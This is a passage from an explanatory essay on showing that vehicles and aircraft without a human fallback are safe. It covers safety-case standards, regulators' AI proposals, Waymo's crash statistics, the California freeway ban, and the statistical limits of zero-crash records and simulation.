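The results should then be judged by how long the slower pilots took. In *Response Timing*, Haworth, Feary and Mumaw considered how early an aircraft should warn its crew that it is flying too slowly. On Asiana Flight 214, the warning came about 11 seconds before impact, too late to be effective. The three researchers recommended allowing enough time for 95% of crews to react, plus the time the engines and aircraft need to respond. They also questioned the fixed response delays used in flight tests, some of which may date from aircraft that pilots flew mostly by hand.

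Suppose response times follow the same kind of lopsided distribution as takeover times, with a median of 8 seconds and a σ of 0.5. The average is then about 9 seconds, and around 40% of pilots are slower than that. An allowance of 18 seconds, the 95th percentile, would still be too short for one pilot in 20. Because 1% of pilots take more than 26 seconds, a manufacturer that wants to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100 needs to allow that long, even if every pilot eventually does the right thing.

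Proving such a claim takes the same 299 successes as in the car example. The FAA's own evaluations typically use two or three airline crews as well as its own pilots. They are used to decide how much training an aircraft requires, and they can reveal serious problems. But if three crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the same confidence level.

Because large tests are expensive, it often makes more sense to change the design so that a pilot's slow response does less harm. Boeing eventually did this with MCAS. The revised software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and always leaves the pilots able to hold the aircraft level with the control column.

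## Showing that a vehicle is safe without a human fallback

When nobody can step in, engineers can no longer class a failure as less severe on the grounds that a pilot would correct it. The automation has to deal with the failure, and with fog, floodwater and anything else beyond the vehicle's abilities. The safety case for such a vehicle rests on four claims:

1. The developer has stated the vehicle's operating limits precisely enough for someone to check whether it is inside them.
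2. The vehicle is acceptably safe inside those limits.
3. The vehicle, or the people running the fleet, will reliably detect that it is about to leave them.
4. What the vehicle does next is safe in the place where it does it.

The Waymo car that entered the San Antonio flood detected the water, so it met the third claim at least in part, but it did not meet the fourth.

A rough calculation shows how the claims combine. A hypothetical fleet's planned routes cross 1,000 flooded roads in a year. Restrictions based on forecasts keep the cars away from 900 of them. At the other 100, the sensors detect the water 95 times, and the cars respond correctly in 93 of those cases. Cars still drive in seven times. Better sensors could prevent at most five of these entries, and better decisions the other two. The real number could easily be higher, because a cloudburst that arrives before any forecast also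 brings the kind of rain that blinds sensors.

Automation without a human fallback must handle a wider range of conditions in an aircraft than in a robotaxi, because an aircraft in flight cannot stop when conditions exceed its limits. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) uses the word "autonomous" only for tasks that no pilot supervises or has any means of performing. Such automation must choose the right action in "all possible operational conditions", because nobody can intervene.

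### Hazards that arise without a fault

The San Antonio car could have ended up in the creek without any part of it failing. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. Engineers look for a weakness in the design and a "triggering condition" that exposes it. With flooding, the weakness might be that the car cannot measure water depth, and the triggering condition might be muddy water in a dip.

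The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A shallow puddle, for example, is known and safe. When a situation is known and hazardous, such as a flooded underpass, the developer can test the car there, improve the car, or keep it away. Hazardous situations that nobody has thought of are more difficult, such as a road that looks merely wet but has had its surface washed away by a flood. Developers search for these by driving and simulating as many varied conditions as they can, and they keep watching for new ones after release.

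Engineers can estimate how likely a fleet is to meet a new kind of situation, even though they can't list those situations in advance. Suppose a fleet has recorded 2,000 encounters with standing water and engineers have sorted them into kinds. If 40 of those kinds have turned up only once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 40 in 2,000, or 2%. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. It assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix as the earlier ones, so it is of little use when the service opens in a new city or meets its first hurricane.

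### What goes into the safety case

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of products that work without human supervision. It does not prescribe a sensor, a test or a pass mark. Developers must state their claims, connect each one to evidence by an argument, and go through long lists of things that might go wrong, addressing each item or explaining why it does not apply. They also choose safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false once the vehicle is in service.

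| Claim | Evidence before release | Sign in service that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions keep cars off roads that are likely to flood | Flood maps, and past storms replayed against the restrictions | A car meets deep water on a road that was open to it |
| Cars detect water in time to stop short of it | Track tests by day and night, in rain, with clear and muddy water | Wheel sensors register water that the cameras and lidar missed |
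| Cars stay out of water of unknown depth | Tests in which the depth is hidden from the software | Any car drives in |
| A car that has stopped is safe where it stands | Maps of low ground, and tests of backing away | Water rises around a stopped car |

The last column matters because the company writes its own safety case and has an incentive to find it convincing. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found in 2009 that work on its safety case had been fatally undermined by an assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment partly to guard against such assumptions, though an assessor still depends on what the developer discloses.

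### Why learned software is hard to certify

Aviation engineers normally certify software by tracing its requirements. They write down what the system must do, break that into smaller requirements, and link each one to the code that implements it and a test that checks it. They treat any code without a requirement as suspect.

A neural network learns to recognise water through training, which adjusts millions of numbers until the network's answers match the labels on its example images. No line of code defines water, and an engineer who reads the numbers learns almost nothing about what the network will do at dusk. Ordinary measures of test coverage do not help either, because one image can run nearly every line of the program. A test can therefore reach full coverage without showing how the network will handle the next image. For these reasons, Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy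 Development of AI Based Applications*, considers the established, requirement-driven approach unsuitable for such systems. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning also states that assuring them "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

Tests on new images help only if the images resemble what the vehicle will encounter. A network may recognise 99% of floods in a test set because the test images, like the training images, show floods from the pavement in daylight. Retraining it on night-time floods changes the same parameters it uses to recognise daytime floods, so engineers have to repeat the old tests after every update.

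Writing down the limits is also harder for a learned component than for the whole vehicle. "No water deeper than 10 centimetres" is a clear limit for a car, but the network receives only pixels, so its limits have to cover brightness, camera angle, reflections and dirt on the lens. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that European guidance contains little on how to derive a learned component's limits from those of the whole vehicle.

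### What the aviation regulators propose

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposed specifications respond to the European Union's AI Act and should keep aviation at its current level of safety. They mainly prepare for AI that assists people or works alongside them (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025), so they do not establish what an aircraft without a pilot would need.

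That question comes up in a separate concept paper, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June. The paper explores "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The guidance is still under development, and the comment period ended only in August.

In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) listed the evidence it wants authorities to ask for. Developers should show how they chose and labelled their data, and that the data represent the conditions of use. They should test abnormal and unusual cases as well as normal ones. After release, they should watch for drift, a gradual change in the incoming data that makes the training out of date. EASA also warned that having a human "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role.

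In the United States, Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the FAA's 2024 AI roadmap has seven principles, including using existing certification processes where possible. The 2025 framework, explicitly a first step, applies a similar approach to automation in general. It also tells designers to avoid words like "teaming", which EASA uses freely, because people who think of automation as a colleague may misjudge what it can do.

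*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work done between 2021 and 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. One technique it assesses is run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor overrides a complex controller. This suits a hazard like terrain, because the monitor can compare the aircraft's position with a map. It is less useful for keeping a car out of deep floodwater, because the monitor would need a depth measurement that the complex software was already unable to provide.

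Neither regulator has yet given developers complete rules for certifying a learned system that flies with nobody able to take over. Robotaxis are already in service, so they provide most of the available evidence on how vehicles perform without a human fallback.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

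| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The first row corresponds to about 180 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo's figures come from crashes it must report to the federal government, regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage estimates, and cover ordinary passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways.

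Waymo adjusts the human crash rate in two ways. It weights the rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which gives a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the total was 56.7 million miles.

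An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but researchers can't make the same comparison for most of its competitors because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

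Automatic emergency braking cannot account for most of Waymo's advantage, although some critics say the comparison mostly shows the value of such systems, because it sets new cars with expensive sensors against a fleet that includes old ones (Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports this and other objections). By Waymo's figures, these systems prevent about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, and those are about a quarter of all crashes, so they would prevent about one crash in eight. Waymo's largest reduction was at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. The reduction was much smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these totals do not show how often the Waymo car was the one in front.

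A better objection is that the software keeps changing. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that it assesses each new release separately. Despite Reimer's objection, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been much safer than the average driver on ordinary city streets.

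### What the average says about storms

The same evidence is of very little use for judging safety in hazardous weather. Waymo does not break down its crash rates by weather. The five areas get hardly any snow, and the human mileage figures are annual averages, so they can't be used to work out how far people drove in the rain.

When Waymo pauses its service for a storm, its cars have no crashes, but some people keep driving, and their crashes count toward the human benchmark. This makes Waymo look safer by comparison, though probably not by much. If people drive 2% of their miles in storms and crash three times as often per mile in them, storms raise their average crash rate by only 4%.

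The larger problem is that a good average could hide a bad record in storms. Suppose Waymo drove 1% of its miles, or 2.7 million, in hazardous weather and had 10 injury crashes per million miles there, or 27 in total. With about 155 crashes over the remaining 269 million miles, its overall rate would still be 0.67 per million. The cars could be nearly three times as dangerous in storms as the average human driver is in all conditions without changing any figure in the table above. There is no evidence that they are, but no one could tell from the published average if they were.

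### The freeway ban

Freeways are also missing from the comparison. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* confirms the date, although many reports appeared only on 17 November, when the department made its statement.

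Two incidents led to the ban, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It suspended freeway rides in every state but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel as a human fallback.

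The ban is consistent with the crash statistics, which cover different roads and measure how often harm occurred. The department acted on behaviour that could have killed a road worker. It also had reason to doubt Waymo's fixes. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had paused its freeway service, recalled nearly 3,900 cars and changed the software. Sataua reports that the company brought the service back gradually from late July. In UL 4600's terms, the November incidents contradicted the safety case's claim that the cars could now recognise a closed road.

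### How little zero crashes can prove

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, and they are too rare for the present mileage to measure. If fatal crashes happen at a steady rate of λ per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, or 0.012 per million. The rate of fatal crashes is slightly lower, because some crashes kill several people. The table shows how well a record of no fatal crashes could rule out a rate higher than the US one, depending on how many of Waymo's miles were in hazardous weather.

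| Share of miles in hazardous weather | Miles | Upper limit with no fatal crashes, per million miles | Compared with US average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27 million | 11 | About 900 times |
| 1% | 2.7 million | 1.1 | About 90 times |
| 5% | 13.6 million | 0.22 | About 18 times |
| All miles, in any weather | 271 million | 0.011 | About the same |

With 1% of the miles in hazardous weather, a record of no fatal crashes would be consistent with a fatal crash rate 90 times the US average in those conditions. To lower that limit to the average, the fleet would have to drive 250 million miles in hazardous weather without a fatal crash, which means 25 billion miles in total. At 200 million miles a year, that would take 125 years. The last row also shows why Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category, since even a record of none over all its miles would barely show that the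 cars match the average.

These limits are optimistic because the formula treats each mile as an independent trial. One storm can hit hundreds of cars running the same software, and if that software handles the storm badly, they may all fail together.

Less severe crashes happen more often, so comparing their rates takes far fewer miles. At the overall human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, 2.7 million miles would produce about 10. If Waymo's cars had only two in that distance, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because the chance of two or fewer at the human rate is about 1 in 400. Waymo could publish its rate in bad weather, but a fair comparison would also need the human rate in the same weather, and Waymo says the mileage data needed to calculate that are lacking.

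### Simulation and near misses

Simulation can supply the storms that the mileage lacks. The usual method is to split the risk into two parts:

crashes per mile = encounters per mile × chance of a crash in each encounter

Road data can be used to estimate how often cars meet a hazard, and simulation to estimate how often they fail when they do. Suppose cars meet a flooded road once every 100,000 miles and drive into deep water in 10 of 10,000 varied simulated floods. The estimated rate is then one such failure per 100 million miles. Showing on the road that the rate is no higher would take about 300 million miles without a failure, more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. But if real muddy water is harder to detect than the simulated kind, and the true chance of driving into deep water is 1 in 100, the rate is ten times the estimate. Track tests remain necessary because only comparing the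 simulator with real water would reveal this error, however many more floods were simulated. The estimate also leaves out the risk from kinds of flood that nobody thought to simulate.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes, such as speeding through a junction. The study cannot show whether the software makes mistakes that people rarely make, because few human crashes involve them.

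Near misses are another source of evidence, since they are far more common than crashes. If the cars had 30 near misses in 2.7 million miles of bad weather, and 1 near miss in 10,000 ended in death, the estimated fatal crash rate would be about a tenth of the US average. At 1 in 100, the rate would be about nine times the average. The estimate depends almost entirely on this ratio, which researchers can estimate for human drivers. The human ratio may not apply to a machine, however, because a machine may have few near misses and yet fail completely when one occurs.

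Near misses are more reliable as a warning than as a way to calculate risk. California decided that three cars in one construction zone closure were too many without needing to know how many such incursions it takes to kill a worker.

### Safer than whom?

Waymo compares its vehicles with the average of all driving in its cities, including driving by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for estimating whether replacing some of that driving reduces injuries, but it is a low standard for an individual vehicle. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher one, under which automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

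If careful drivers crash half as often as the average, a car that crashes 20% less often than the average still crashes 60% more often than they do. Waymo's cars would still be safer than these drivers on ordinary streets, because a driver would have to be more than five times as safe as the average to match them. But nobody records how many miles careful people drive, so their crash rate is a guess. Waymo instead uses simulated conflicts to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. Reimer wants a higher standard, and told Sataua that robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

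An airliner without pilots would have to meet an even stricter standard than a driverless car, because it would replace professional crews rather than average drivers. Those crews fly to written weather limits, and a dispatcher can cancel the flight.

In a storm, even the careful driver may be the wrong comparison, because a careful person might not drive at all. Suppose the risk in a storm is 10 injuries per million trips for a human driver and 3 per million for a robotaxi. Of a million people who would take the robotaxi, 200,000 would otherwise have driven and the rest would have stayed at home. The service would then raise the expected number of injuries from 2 among the 200,000 drivers to 3 among the million passengers, even though the robotaxi is more than three times as safe per trip.

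Running the service reduces injuries only if the share of riders who would otherwise drive is greater than

robotaxi risk / human risk = 3/10

In this example, that means more than 30% of them. The share will be high among nurses on their way to a night shift and low among people going out to dinner. Staying at home can also cause harm, since people may miss a hospital appointment or fail to leave before a flood arrives. A company could therefore reasonably stop ordinary rides in a storm but keep some cars running for essential trips, provided it had evidence that those cars could handle the roads.
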